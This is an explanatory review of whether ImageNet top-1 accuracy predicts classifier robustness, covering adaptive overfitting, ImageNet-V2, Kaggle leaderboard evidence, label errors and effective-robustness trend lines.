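# ImageNet Accuracy as a Predictor of Robustness, and Models That Overfit the Benchmark

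## What is being compared when ImageNet accuracy is plotted against robustness?

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that computer vision researchers use to train and compare image classifiers, which are programs that name what a picture shows. For more than a decade, the field has commonly measured a classifier's quality by its score on one part of this collection. People also rely partly on that score when they choose models for quite different work, such as reading tissue slides or identifying animals in camera-trap photographs. This practice has some support, because models that score higher on ImageNet usually also do better on pictures unlike the ones they learned from, which is roughly what researchers mean by robustness. Some models, however, do worse on other pictures than expected from their ImageNet scores, and the usual complaint is that they have "overfitted"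 the benchmark. Both claims are vague, because researchers test models on other pictures in several different kinds of experiment and use "overfitted" for at least two different faults.

### The benchmark and its missing test set

The full ImageNet holds more than 14 million images. The benchmark, ImageNet-1k, is a subset that the organisers of an annual competition have left unchanged since 2012. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team built it. They chose 1,000 categories, none of which contains another, including 120 dog breeds. They gathered candidate pictures from Flickr and other search engines, paid online workers to vote on whether each picture showed its category, and kept a picture only if a convincing majority agreed. Each picture has one label. The team rechecked 1,500 of the test images by hand and found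 five wrong labels.

The images are split into 1,281,167 for training, 50,000 for validation (50 per category) and 100,000 for testing. ImageNet accuracy here means top-1 accuracy, the share of the 50,000 validation images on which the model's first guess matches the label. All wrong guesses count equally, so calling a whippet an Italian greyhound is as much an error as calling it a teapot. The more lenient top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the label is among the model's five best guesses.

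The headline ImageNet accuracy comes from the validation set, which departs from textbook practice. Researchers would normally use validation images to choose between versions of a model, and use the test set only once, at the end. ImageNet began that way. The organisers kept the test labels secret and scored predictions on their own server, and the rules on the official ImageNet site allow no more than two submissions a week. The validation labels are public and can be used without limit, so researchers came to rely on them for convenience. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) evaluated their models on the validation images and then obtained a final figure from the test server. Tan and Le (2019) noted in *EfficientNet* that most papers since 2017 had reported only validation accuracy, and they did the same in their main results.

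Recent work still uses ImageNet's 50,000 validation images as a test set. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) does this, and holds out 50,000 training images for validation. But Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) point out in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that researchers commonly develop architectures and tune settings on the same validation images they use to report their results.

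### Three experiments that share a name

In direct testing, the simplest way to measure a model's robustness, researchers leave the model unchanged, show it new pictures of the categories it was trained to recognize, and count the right answers. The new pictures come from another source or period, or are in another style. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models this way in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. The difference between the training data and the test data is called the distribution shift. Here, ImageNet accuracy is the in-distribution accuracy, and accuracy on the new pictures is the out-of-distribution accuracy. The two are comparable only if they cover the same categories. ObjectNet, one of the shifted collections, shares only 113 categories with ImageNet, so Taori and colleagues recomputed each model's ImageNet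 accuracy on those categories before plotting the two accuracies against each other.

Most users want a model to classify something other than ImageNet's 1,000 categories, such as 37 breeds of pet or 100 kinds of aircraft. They start from a pretrained model because it already responds to useful visual patterns. They then either continue training all of its weights on the new task (fine-tuning) or leave the model fixed and train a simple linear classifier on its outputs (a linear probe). Accuracy on the new task is called transfer accuracy. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) compares 16 networks on 12 datasets in both ways. It also trains the same architectures on each new task from random starting weights, which isolates the effect of the network's design from that of ImageNet's pictures. In transfer experiments of this kind, the test pictures come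 from much the same source as the new training pictures, so strictly speaking the experiments test how well a model adapts to a new task, not its robustness.

The third experiment, transfer under shift, does both. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection*, Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 100 pretrained models on a new task and tested them on a kind of picture that the fine-tuning had left out. One of their datasets, PACS, shows seven categories of object as photographs, cartoons, sketches and art. They fine-tuned the models on the first three and tested them on the art. ImageNet accuracy here is a score on another dataset from before the fine-tuning, so it is neither the in-distribution nor the out-of-distribution accuracy of the final classifier. A correlation between ImageNet accuracy and out-of-distribution accuracy is therefore more surprising than a correlation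 in direct testing, and one would expect it to be easier to break.

The relationship between ImageNet accuracy and robustness does seem to fail in some cases. Naganuma and colleagues found that EfficientNets fell below the general trend when they tested transferred models under distribution shift, but sat on the trend when they tested unmodified models on shifted ImageNet pictures. ImageNet accuracy can therefore predict a model's robustness in one experiment and fail to predict it in another.

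### The models on the plot

Five families of architecture recur in these comparisons. ResNets, which He and colleagues introduced, add the input of each block of layers to its output, a shortcut that makes networks of more than 100 layers trainable. EfficientNets start from a small network found by automated search, which Tan and Le enlarged in depth, width and image resolution together to give eight sizes, B0 to B7. RegNets follow simple rules for width and depth, which Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues (2020) derived in *Designing Network Design Spaces* by studying populations of networks rather than searching for a single best one. These three are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Vision transformers instead cut the image into patches and relate them to one another with attention, a mechanism also used in language models. ConvNeXt is a convolutional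 network modernised with design choices borrowed from vision transformers.

A model depends on its training recipe as well as its architecture, so the same ResNet can appear several times on one plot, once for each recipe. The recipe is the loss, optimiser, augmentation, regularisation and schedule used to train the weights.

### How to read the scatter plot

The standard plot has one point per model, with ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis and accuracy on another test on the vertical axis. Five invented models are enough to show what we can learn from this plot.

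| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on the other test | What the line predicts | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70.0% | 53.8% | 53.8% | 0 |
| B | 75.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0 |
| C | 80.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0 |
| D | 85.0% | 73.9% | 73.9% | 0 |
| E | 83.0% | 65.0% | 70.9% | −5.9 points |

For models A to D, but not E, the odds of a right answer on the other test are exactly half the odds on ImageNet. Model B, for example, gets 3 pictures right for every one wrong on ImageNet, and 1.5 right for every one wrong on the other test.

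Pearson's r, which measures how tightly the points gather around a line, is 0.94 when computed on the log-odds of the five models. Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, is 0.90 because C and E swap places. Rank correlation is more relevant to someone who only wants to pick the best model. Kornblith and colleagues report Pearson's r in their main text and the rank correlation in an appendix.

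The slope measures how much the score on the other test changes with each point gained on ImageNet. It is separate from the correlation, which can be perfect whether the line is steep or nearly flat. From A to D, the invented models gain 15 points on ImageNet and about 20 on the other test, a slope of 1.34 in plain percentages.

A single model's distance from the line is its residual, which Taori and colleagues call effective robustness when the other test is a distribution shift. E's residual is −5.9 points. Despite this, E still beats A and B on the other test. But it loses to C, which scores three points lower on ImageNet, so the ImageNet leaderboard puts E and C in the wrong order for that test.

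A high r can hide quite a lot of this. A user with no interest in weak models would drop A and B, and r would then fall from 0.94 for all five models to 0.72 for the remaining three. A wide range of accuracies raises r, and the models of Recht and colleagues run from 21% to 83% on ImageNet, while those of Kornblith and colleagues run only from 71.6% to 80.8%. Averaging over datasets also tends to raise r. The r of 0.96 that Kornblith and colleagues report for fine-tuning relates ImageNet accuracy to the average over 12 datasets, whereas a user has one.

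A model's distance from the line also depends on which models the line is fitted to. The line in the table is fitted to A to D. If E is included, the line tilts towards it and E's shortfall shrinks from 5.9 points to 4.1. Taori and colleagues fitted their line only to standard models, those trained on ImageNet without any special measure for robustness. Very small distances may also be noise. On a test set of 50,000 images, chance moves a score near 80% by about a third of a point either way (a 95% interval). On 10,000 images, the size of the largest test set that Recht and colleagues collected, chance moves it by up to a full point.

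### Why the axes are stretched

Most of these plots transform accuracy p using either the logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is the logarithm of the odds, or the probit, Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Both map 50% to zero and stretch the scale towards 0% and 100%. In practice, the choice between them makes little difference.

Kornblith and colleagues use logit axes because a percentage point does not mean the same thing everywhere. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors, while going from 50% to 51% hardly changes it. Moving a given distance along a logit axis always multiplies the odds by the same factor. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) add in *Accuracy on the Line* that a quantity confined between 0 and 1 can follow a straight line only over a limited range. For example, in plain percentages, the line through the invented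 models A and D reaches zero at an ImageNet accuracy of about 30%, so it predicts a negative score for any weaker model. Recht and colleagues also found that a straight line fit their models better on probit axes than on plain ones, across the whole range from 21% to 83%.

The scale can also change the conclusion. In percentage points, A loses 16.2 on the other test and D only 11.1, so the better model also looks more robust. On logit axes, both lose exactly ln 2, and the slope is 1. A finding that better models lose less may therefore come from the choice of axes rather than from the models, and a reader should check the axes before accepting a claim about slope.

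### Two things "overfits ImageNet" can mean

ImageNet accuracy is measured on pictures outside the training set, so overfitting here does not mean memorising the training pictures.

Adaptive overfitting concerns the 50,000 validation images themselves. If researchers try thousands of variants and keep those that score best on the same images, some of the winners will owe their place to luck with those particular images. Recht and colleagues define the resulting adaptivity gap as the difference between a model's error on the test set and its error on the whole population from which the test set comes. Fresh pictures from the same source would expose it. The inflated scores would drop, and if later models had gone through more of this selection, their gains would shrink or vanish on the fresh pictures. (Recht and colleagues built such a set, ImageNet-V2.)

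Benchmark specialisation is a different fault. The model's ImageNet score is accurate, and it would score as well on new pictures of the same kind, so testing on them will not reveal the problem. But its design or training recipe favours what ImageNet rewards, including telling 120 breeds of dog apart in web photographs, and the benefit does not carry over to other work. Specialisation shows when the model falls below the trend line on other tasks, after fine-tuning or with a linear probe, despite keeping its score on new ImageNet pictures.

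Suppose the other test in the table measures accuracy on a new task after fine-tuning. To find out why E falls below the line, one could test the original model, before fine-tuning, on 50,000 new ImageNet pictures. If it got about 79% of them right instead of 83%, E would be on the line when plotted by its true ImageNet accuracy, and adaptive overfitting would explain the whole shortfall. If it still got 83%, specialisation would be the better guess.

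Tan and Le ran a test close to this one on EfficientNets, sending the predictions of all eight sizes to the server that holds the secret test labels. Every size scored between 0.04 and 0.13 points higher there than on the validation images. Russakovsky and colleagues had divided the newly collected images between validation and test at random, so the two scores are closely comparable, and the result leaves very little room for adaptive overfitting. Naganuma and colleagues write that EfficientNets may be "overfitting to ImageNet-1k", which fits the evidence if it means specialisation. Even specialisation is uncertain, because a model may also fall below the line after fine-tuning if the fine-tuning settings suit its family less well than others.

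## Has repeated use of the ImageNet validation set made its scores unreliable?

Tan and Le's check against the secret test labels suggests that EfficientNets have little adaptive overfitting, but it covers only one family of models. Since 2012, researchers have chosen architectures and settings by their scores on the same 50,000 validation images. The evidence collected since 2019 suggests that this has inflated the scores very little, although in theory the effect could have been large. It also suggests that wrong labels are now a bigger problem.

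### How choosing a winner inflates its score

A model's score on a test set is its true accuracy, the share of all such pictures it would classify correctly, plus some luck in which images the test contains. For a model with a true accuracy of 75.6%, the luck on 50,000 images has a standard deviation of 0.19 points. Suppose a team trains 1,000 versions of this model, all equally good and with unrelated errors, and publishes the one with the highest score. The highest of 1,000 such scores is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the published model would score about 76.2%, roughly 0.6 points above its true accuracy.

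The standard bound applies to k models that a team fixes before seeing any results on the n test images. The probability that at least one score differs from the model's true accuracy by ε or more is at most 2k·exp(−2nε²). For a single model the limit is 2·exp(−2nε²), and multiplying by k covers the worst case, in which no set of test images would put more than one score off by that much. With 95% probability, all k scores are therefore within √(ln(40k)/(2n)) of the true accuracies. For n = 50,000, this margin is 1.0 point for a thousand models and only 1.3 points for a million, because it depends on k only through a logarithm. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) replaces the general formula with an exact calculation for models that are 75.6% accurate. It calculates that a team could test 257,397 such models on the validation set and still have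 a 95% chance that every score is within one point of the true accuracy.

In practice, researchers look at the latest results before designing the next model, which makes the guarantee far weaker than it is for a fixed list of models. A score on n images can take n + 1 values, and each value could lead the researcher to try a different model next. After k rounds the researcher has tested only k models, but could have ended up testing any of about (n + 1)^(k−1), and the bound has to cover them all. The bound depends on the logarithm of that number, which is roughly k·log n, so the possible error grows from the order of √(log k / n) to about √(k/n). For a thousand models and 50,000 images, √(k/n) is about 14 percentage points.

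Errors of about this size can occur. If 5,000 programs guess at random on a test with two categories and 50,000 images, the best of them will score about 50.8%. But someone who sees all the scores can keep the answers of every program that scored above 50%, reverse the answers of every program that scored below it, and have all 5,000 vote. The vote will score about 60% on these images and 50% on any others, because each score reveals a little about the test labels and the vote combines that information. Mania and colleagues point out that this resembles the common practice of combining selected models into an ensemble.

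### A second validation set

In theory, then, the error could be anywhere from negligible to severe. To find out how large it was, Recht and colleagues built ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 new images that they tried to match to the validation set as closely as possible. Their pictures came from Flickr, the source of almost all the validation images, and were mostly from the year after ImageNet's 2012 release. They sorted the search results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" ranking might itself depend on a model trained on ImageNet. This gave them 208,145 candidate images.

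At least ten paid online workers then saw each candidate image in a grid that also contained original validation images, and selected the images that showed the category. The share of workers who selected an image is its selection frequency. The team removed near-duplicates and checked the chosen images by hand. At one stage, about half of the "great white sharks" were museum models or statues, so the team replaced some of these images.

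ImageNet-V2 has three versions, all drawn from the same pool, with ten images per category. MatchedFrequency, the version people usually mean by ImageNet-V2, matches the validation set's distribution of selection frequencies in each category. Threshold0.7 contains images that at least 70% of workers selected, and TopImages contains the images with the highest selection frequencies.

| Version | Mean selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
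|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The original validation images had a mean selection frequency of 0.71.

On MatchedFrequency, models lost between 11 and 14 points, far more than the one point that chance could explain, but their order barely changed. Architecture search produced both PNASNet, which fell from first place on the old images (82.9%) to third (72.2%), and NASNet, which rose from fourth to first. ResNet-152 stayed 21st, and AlexNet, which won the 2012 competition, stayed 64th. A straight line fits the old and new accuracies well, with a slope of 1.11 (95% interval 1.07 to 1.19).

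The slope is the main argument against adaptive overfitting. From AlexNet to PNASNet, accuracy rises by 26.4 points on the old images and 28.2 on the new ones. If later models owed part of their lead to more rounds of selection on the validation images, the slope would be below 1, and in an extreme case accuracy on the new images would stop rising. Recht and colleagues found a still steeper slope, 1.69, on a new test set for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten categories that takes much less compute to experiment on and has probably had more tuning.

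This argument is a little weaker than it looks, because the slope of 1.11 is in plain percentages, and on a harder test that scale alone can push a slope above 1, as it did for the invented models A to D. On logit axes, the line from AlexNet to PNASNet has a slope of about 0.91. If the new images had cut PNASNet's odds by the same factor as AlexNet's, it would have scored 74.6% rather than 72.2%. Selection luck could explain a couple of points of that difference, but so could a wider mix of easy and hard images in the new test set. The results still rule out large-scale overfitting, which would have flattened the line and scrambled the ranking.

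Recht and colleagues also concede that selection might have inflated every model's score by the same amount, which would not change the slope. One of their side experiments provides evidence against this. They retrained a ResNet-50 five times, each time holding out a different 50,000 training images for testing and adding the validation images to the training data. Its top-5 accuracy on the held-out images was between 92.55% and 92.62%, against 92.5% on the validation set and 84.7% on ImageNet-V2. The experiment covers only one architecture, and researchers tune on training images too, but Tan and Le's check against the secret test labels supports the same conclusion.

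### Why the new images were harder

If overfitting did not cause the drop, the images must have. Accuracy on the three versions depends heavily on which images were chosen. It differs by 14 points between TopImages and MatchedFrequency, about as much as between the weakest and strongest networks since AlexNet. Workers had selected the MatchedFrequency images as often as the original ones, so it was still odd that models scored lower on them.

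Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced this to noise in the selection frequencies. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how recognisable an image is. The validation images had already passed a quality filter, but the new Flickr pool still contained many poor pictures. So a Flickr picture selected by eight out of ten workers is more likely than a validation image with the same count to be a mediocre picture that happened to get generous workers. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping coins ten times each to match fair coins with coins that always land heads. The few fair coins that land heads all ten times would be wrongly treated as matches.

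Engstrom and colleagues tested this explanation by showing both sets of images to 40 new workers per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the validation images and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2, so the ImageNet-V2 images were harder to recognise. Engstrom and colleagues then repeated the matching on Recht and colleagues' data with five workers' votes per image instead of ten, which adds noise. The drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, which also fits the explanation.

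Engstrom and colleagues then estimated how models would have done if the match had been good. Reweighting the images by the new frequencies cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Those frequencies are also noisy, and a standard correction, the jackknife, reduced the drop to 4.6. Their preferred method, which fits a statistical model of the true frequencies, reduced it to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. The exact figure depends on the fitted model, but even reweighting, the crudest of the three methods, accounts for half of the drop.

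The correction also lowers the slope to 1.01 ± 0.09, so later models no longer appear to gain more on the new images than their ImageNet scores suggest. This removes a striking piece of evidence against adaptive overfitting, but it is not evidence that overfitting occurred, because one would expect a slope of 1 between two tests of nearly equal difficulty if there were none. The margin of error still allows for some overfitting. At a slope of 0.92, about 2 of the 26 points between AlexNet and PNASNet would not carry over to the new images. The remaining 3.6-point gap could also include some adaptive overfitting, along with ordinary differences between the two collections and further bias from the workers, and Engstrom and colleagues could not separate these.

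### Cleaner evidence from Kaggle

ImageNet-V2's images are both new and different in kind from the originals, so a drop in accuracy on them could come from either overfitting or the difference in images. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, avoids this problem by splitting each test set in two, usually at random. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout the contest and can tune their models to them. Scores on the private part decide the winner and stay hidden until the end. Adaptive overfitting should therefore make public scores higher than private ones.

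Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each, focusing on the 34 that used plain accuracy. In nearly all of these 34, the two scores agreed closely, even in a contest with 35,247 submissions. Five had large average gaps, but one of these had a non-random split, three had very small test sets, and one had data from only seven people.

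Roelofs and colleagues did find some overfitting. In many contests, the gaps between the two scores were larger than chance would predict. This was most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among each team's first attempt, as one would expect from tuning. But the gaps were small, typically under one point of accuracy. The researchers tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting, and the ImageNet validation set has 50,000.

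Small effects can still decide the order near the top of a leaderboard. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson in which the team in first place on the public leaderboard finished eighth. The team had said it was adjusting its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. A lead of a few tenths of a point on ImageNet may also come only from such tuning.

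### Why the test set wears out so slowly

One likely reason is that researchers make little use of the information in the scores. *The Ladder* (2015), by Blum and Hardt, proposes a leaderboard that reveals a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best. This blocks tricks like the vote of random guessers, which depends on knowing even the bad scores. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers already do something similar, since they build on the current best model and ignore the failures.

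Mania and colleagues offer another reason, which is that models tend to be right and wrong on the same images. If two models are right on exactly the same images, testing the second adds no new chance of a fluke. Across 66 ImageNet models, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their errors had been unrelated. All 66 were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on 4.7%. Among the 20 best models from an architecture search on CIFAR-10, pairs matched in this way on 97.6% of images, compared with about 94% if their errors had been unrelated.

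How much protection this similarity gives is less certain. Without further assumptions, Mania and colleagues could prove only that it lets researchers test about four times as many models, which is little help when the number of possible choices grows exponentially. They reach a far larger number, 100 million models, by assuming that some images are easy for every model and that errors on the rest are independent. Real models do not fit these assumptions exactly, but Mania and colleagues argue that the mismatch probably makes their figure too low. Similarity may well be part of the explanation, but the main reason to trust ImageNet scores is the tests with fresh data.

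### Wrong labels

A score can also mislead because some validation labels are wrong. In 2020, Beyer and colleagues had people recheck the labels by accepting or rejecting categories that a set of models proposed for each image. In 2026, Volkov and colleagues published a second relabelling, ReImageNet, in which annotators drew a box around every object they noticed. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares the two. The share of original labels that are wrong is 11.1% by ReImageNet's standard and 15.7% by the 2020 standard, and the two relabellings disagree on 14% of images about whether the original label is right. Russakovsky and colleagues had found only five errors in 1,500 test images. The estimated error rate therefore depends a good deal on who checks the labels and how.

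If about 11.1% of the validation labels are wrong, a model that named only objects present in the picture could score no more than about 89%. Any model that scores higher must be reproducing some of the wrong labels, presumably because the training labels contain similar mistakes. This would be a form of benchmark specialisation, and testing on new images labelled by the same process would not reveal it.

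In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) reviewed what one can validly infer from ImageNet results. They conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better more firmly than claims about how accurate a model is. They report that models keep largely the same order when a picture can have several correct labels, but that the gains from one model to the next shrink under Beyer and colleagues' labels. They still list adaptivity, the repeated use of the same test data to develop models, as a concern.

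Wrong labels do the most damage in benchmarks built from images that models get wrong. Models are marked wrong on mislabelled images as well as hard ones, so this kind of filter collects labelling errors. Guo found 1,892 validation images that all 66 ImageNet-trained classifiers in his main set get wrong, and 61% of those with a clear annotation have a wrong label. Only 11% are correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which are the images a hard benchmark is meant to contain. In ImageNet-Hard, a published benchmark of this kind, 32% of the images that come from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. In ImageNet-A, where people picked out clear pictures after the filtering, the figure is about 10%, no higher than in ImageNet itself.

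Guo then rescored 103 models on the ImageNet part of ImageNet-Hard. When he added the corrected labels to the accepted answers, the best model's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. When he accepted only the corrected labels and left out pictures that show none of the 1,000 categories, its score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because the model also lost credit for naming objects that were not in the pictures. Under this stricter scoring, about 96% of model pairs stayed in the same order, and no model in the top ten moved by more than two places.

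Comparisons with a trend line are more sensitive to changes in the labels. Guo calculated effective robustness on the whole of ImageNet-Hard for 22 models trained to match pictures with captions. The models were 3.7 points below the line with the original labels and 2.1 points above it with corrected labels. Many of those corrections came from AI judges rather than people. On the part that people had relabelled, the models were below the line with both sets of labels, by 12.5 points with the original ones and 8.4 with the corrected ones.

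## How closely does ImageNet accuracy predict accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet?

Recht and colleagues built ImageNet-V2 to resemble the ImageNet validation set, so it is not very surprising that models ranked in nearly the same order on both. Other test sets differ much more from ImageNet, with sketches, odd viewpoints or artificial fog. Among models trained only on ImageNet, those with higher ImageNet accuracy usually do better on these test sets too, and ImageNet accuracy often predicts the results very well when the models differ widely in quality. It is much less reliable for predicting which of two similarly accurate models will do better, especially on drawings or paintings rather than photographs.

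### The shifted test sets

Besides ImageNet-V2, researchers mostly use five test sets, and *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) describes several of them. ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs from 200 ImageNet categories, downloaded from Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites and selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions of objects in 200 categories, including art, cartoons and sculptures. ImageNet-Sketch has 50,889 black-and-white drawings covering all 1,000 categories. ObjectNet consists of photographs taken specifically for testing, with controlled backgrounds, viewpoints and object rotations. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) still uses it as a held-out final test. ImageNet-C, the only artificial set of the five, applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation images at five strengths each, including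 noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression (*Neutralizing Token Aggregation via Information Augmentation for Efficient Test-Time Adaptation*, 2025).

ImageNet-A's pictures were chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, and this distorts any plot that uses them. A ResNet-50 scores about 76% on ImageNet. Taori and colleagues found that models below this level scored close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, which is what guessing among 200 categories would give. Above it, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. The trend therefore bends sharply at the ResNet-50's accuracy. A model a few points above the bend looks far more robust than one just below it, but the bend would be somewhere else if a different network had filtered the pictures.

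### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues tested their 204 models under 213 conditions, most of them artificial corruptions of various kinds and strengths. They fitted the trend line to 78 standard models. Another 86 had some feature meant to make them more robust, such as special data augmentation. In their notation, the effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ and acc₂ are its accuracies on the standard and shifted tests, and β gives the line's prediction. They fit the line on logit axes, but ρ itself is in ordinary percentage points.

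In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second model loses 14 points instead of 5, but it still scores one point higher on the shifted test, so it is the better choice for someone who only wants the most right answers. To calculate effective robustness, ρ, we also need a line that predicts shifted accuracy from standard accuracy. If the shift halves the odds of a right answer, as it did for the invented models A to D, the line predicts 66.7% for the first model and 81.8% for the second. Their effective robustness is then +8.3 and −5.8 points.

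A method can also raise a model's effective robustness while lowering its accuracy on shifted data. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a method causes in a given model. Adversarial training, which trains a model on images altered slightly to fool it, shows why both measures are needed. In one video test, a model gets credit for a group of nearly identical frames only if it classifies all of them correctly. ResNet-50s with adversarial training were on average 4.3 points above the line on this test but scored 8.5 points lower than the ordinary ResNet-50. They were above the line because they had lost so much accuracy on single frames that the line predicted an even lower score.

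### Few robustness methods helped on new photographs

The line fits ImageNet-V2 almost perfectly, with an r² of 1.00 after rounding. (Here r², the square of Pearson's r, is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.) The r² is 0.95 on ObjectNet, and 0.95 and 0.83 on two sets of single video frames. The second of these sets has only 2,530 images, and its categories match ImageNet's poorly.

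Most of the 86 models with robustness features stayed close to the line on these photographs. The main exceptions in the whole collection were trained on far more data than ImageNet, and the best of them reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNet-V2 only from 8.6 points to 7.5. A few augmentation methods helped on one of the video sets but not consistently on the others.

ImageNet-R gave a different result. Combining two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, put a model 11.2 points above the line. A network with adversarial training and an added denoising step was 22.7 points above it, and its accuracy on ImageNet-R rose by 5.7 points, so this was a real gain. One likely reason is that relying on shape helps with art, since a cartoon of a dog keeps the dog's shape but loses the texture of its fur. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested models on images whose shape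 and texture point to different categories. Adversarially trained models based 72% of their decisions on shape, against 29% for the corresponding ordinary models. The finding that robustness methods do little under natural shifts is therefore well supported for photographs but not for art.

Robustness to artificial corruptions is also a poor predictor of robustness to other shifts. Many models had high effective robustness to corruptions, but across the non-standard models, its correlation with effective robustness was only 0.24 on ImageNet-V2 and −0.01 on ObjectNet. The highest correlation, 0.61, was for one of the video datasets. Training on one kind of corruption mostly helped with that kind alone. ImageNet-C may also be getting too easy. *LAION-C* (2025) reports that current models average close to 60% or more on it, and proposes a harder set of distortions on which models differ more.

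### The same pattern on other data

Miller and colleagues asked whether straight lines also appear outside ImageNet. They trained many models on the same source of data, varying the architecture, settings and amount of data, then tested each on held-out data from that source and on shifted data. They plotted the two accuracies against each other on probit axes. In all, they trained more than 3,000 models.

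| Training data | Shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a remake of its test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, same categories but images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Rendered objects (estimating pose) | New lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst-scoring region | 162 | 0.984 |
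| Camera traps, no pretraining | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |
| Camera traps, pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |

Only the first row uses ImageNet accuracy as the predictor. The others use accuracy on held-out data from the task itself. The 0.984 for satellite images therefore means that a model's accuracy on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 predicts its accuracy on those from 2016 to 2018, even in the region where it does worst, which was usually Africa.

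The camera-trap task is to classify photographs into 182 classes, one of which is "no animal". The training photographs came from 243 cameras and the shifted ones from 48 others, with different angles, lighting and backgrounds. The fit is much looser here, and some of the scatter is probably measurement error. Miller and colleagues scored models by macro F1, which gives every species equal weight, even though many have ten or fewer test photographs. Some labels were also wrong because they were assigned to whole video clips, and the animal was missing from some frames. Filtering out doubtful frames raised R² by 0.01 or 0.02. But noisy scores are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the pretrained models were tested on the same photographs and had an R² of 0.881, unless the models without pretraining also covered a narrower range of scores.

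Miller and colleagues also found shifts with no clear linear trend, including some kinds of artificial noise. They report that trends are generally more linear on ImageNet-C than on the corresponding corruptions of CIFAR-10.

### Why better training usually moves a model along the line

In some of these experiments, Miller and colleagues changed one thing at a time, using CIFAR-10 and its remake. They varied model size, regularisation and optimiser settings, tested networks after every pass through the training data, and trained on random subsets of between 1% and 80% of it. The models stayed on the original line in every case, with an R² of 0.99. Even old methods such as nearest neighbours, which have almost nothing in common with deep networks, fell on it. A strong network stopped early and a weak one trained to the end therefore had about the same accuracy on the remake if they had the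 same accuracy on the original test set.

Taori and colleagues got a similar result on ImageNet. They cut the training set by factors of 2 to 32, and in a second experiment reduced the number of categories to 500, 250 and 125. Both changes affected accuracy but not effective robustness on ImageNet-V2.

Both accuracies probably rise together because a bigger network, longer training or more photographs from the same source helps the model learn the patterns in that source more fully. Many of those patterns also hold in the shifted pictures, but none of these changes teaches the model anything specific to those pictures. A model leaves the line only if it learns something that helps more on one test than on the other, which normally requires different data or a training method that changes which patterns it relies on.

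Large models may be more robust because of their higher ordinary accuracy rather than their size itself. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of shifts that gradually increase in strength, tested several sizes of the vision transformer DeiT3 and found that larger versions lost less accuracy. But the number of parameters no longer explained the improvement after the researchers controlled for ordinary accuracy.

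### Two models one point apart

Even with an R² of 0.996, a small difference in ImageNet accuracy between two models may not appear on the shifted version. It depends on how large the difference is compared with the scatter around the line.

Suppose the accuracies of a group of models on a shifted test have a standard deviation of 8 points. With an R² of 0.996, the typical distance from the line is 8 × √(1 − 0.996), or about 0.5 points. If the line predicts that one model will beat another by a point, and their distances from the line are independent and normally distributed, the prediction will be right about 92% of the time. With an R² of 0.95, as on ObjectNet, the typical distance is 1.8 points and the prediction will be right only about 65% of the time. So an R² of 0.95 is not much help in choosing between two close competitors, even though the fit looks excellent on a scatter plot.

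Miller and colleagues conjecture that, for models trained in the usual way, the line predicts accuracy on ImageNet-V2 to within one point. Even if this is right, a model that leads another by one point on ImageNet could trail it on ImageNet-V2, because the first could be a point below the line and the second a point above it.

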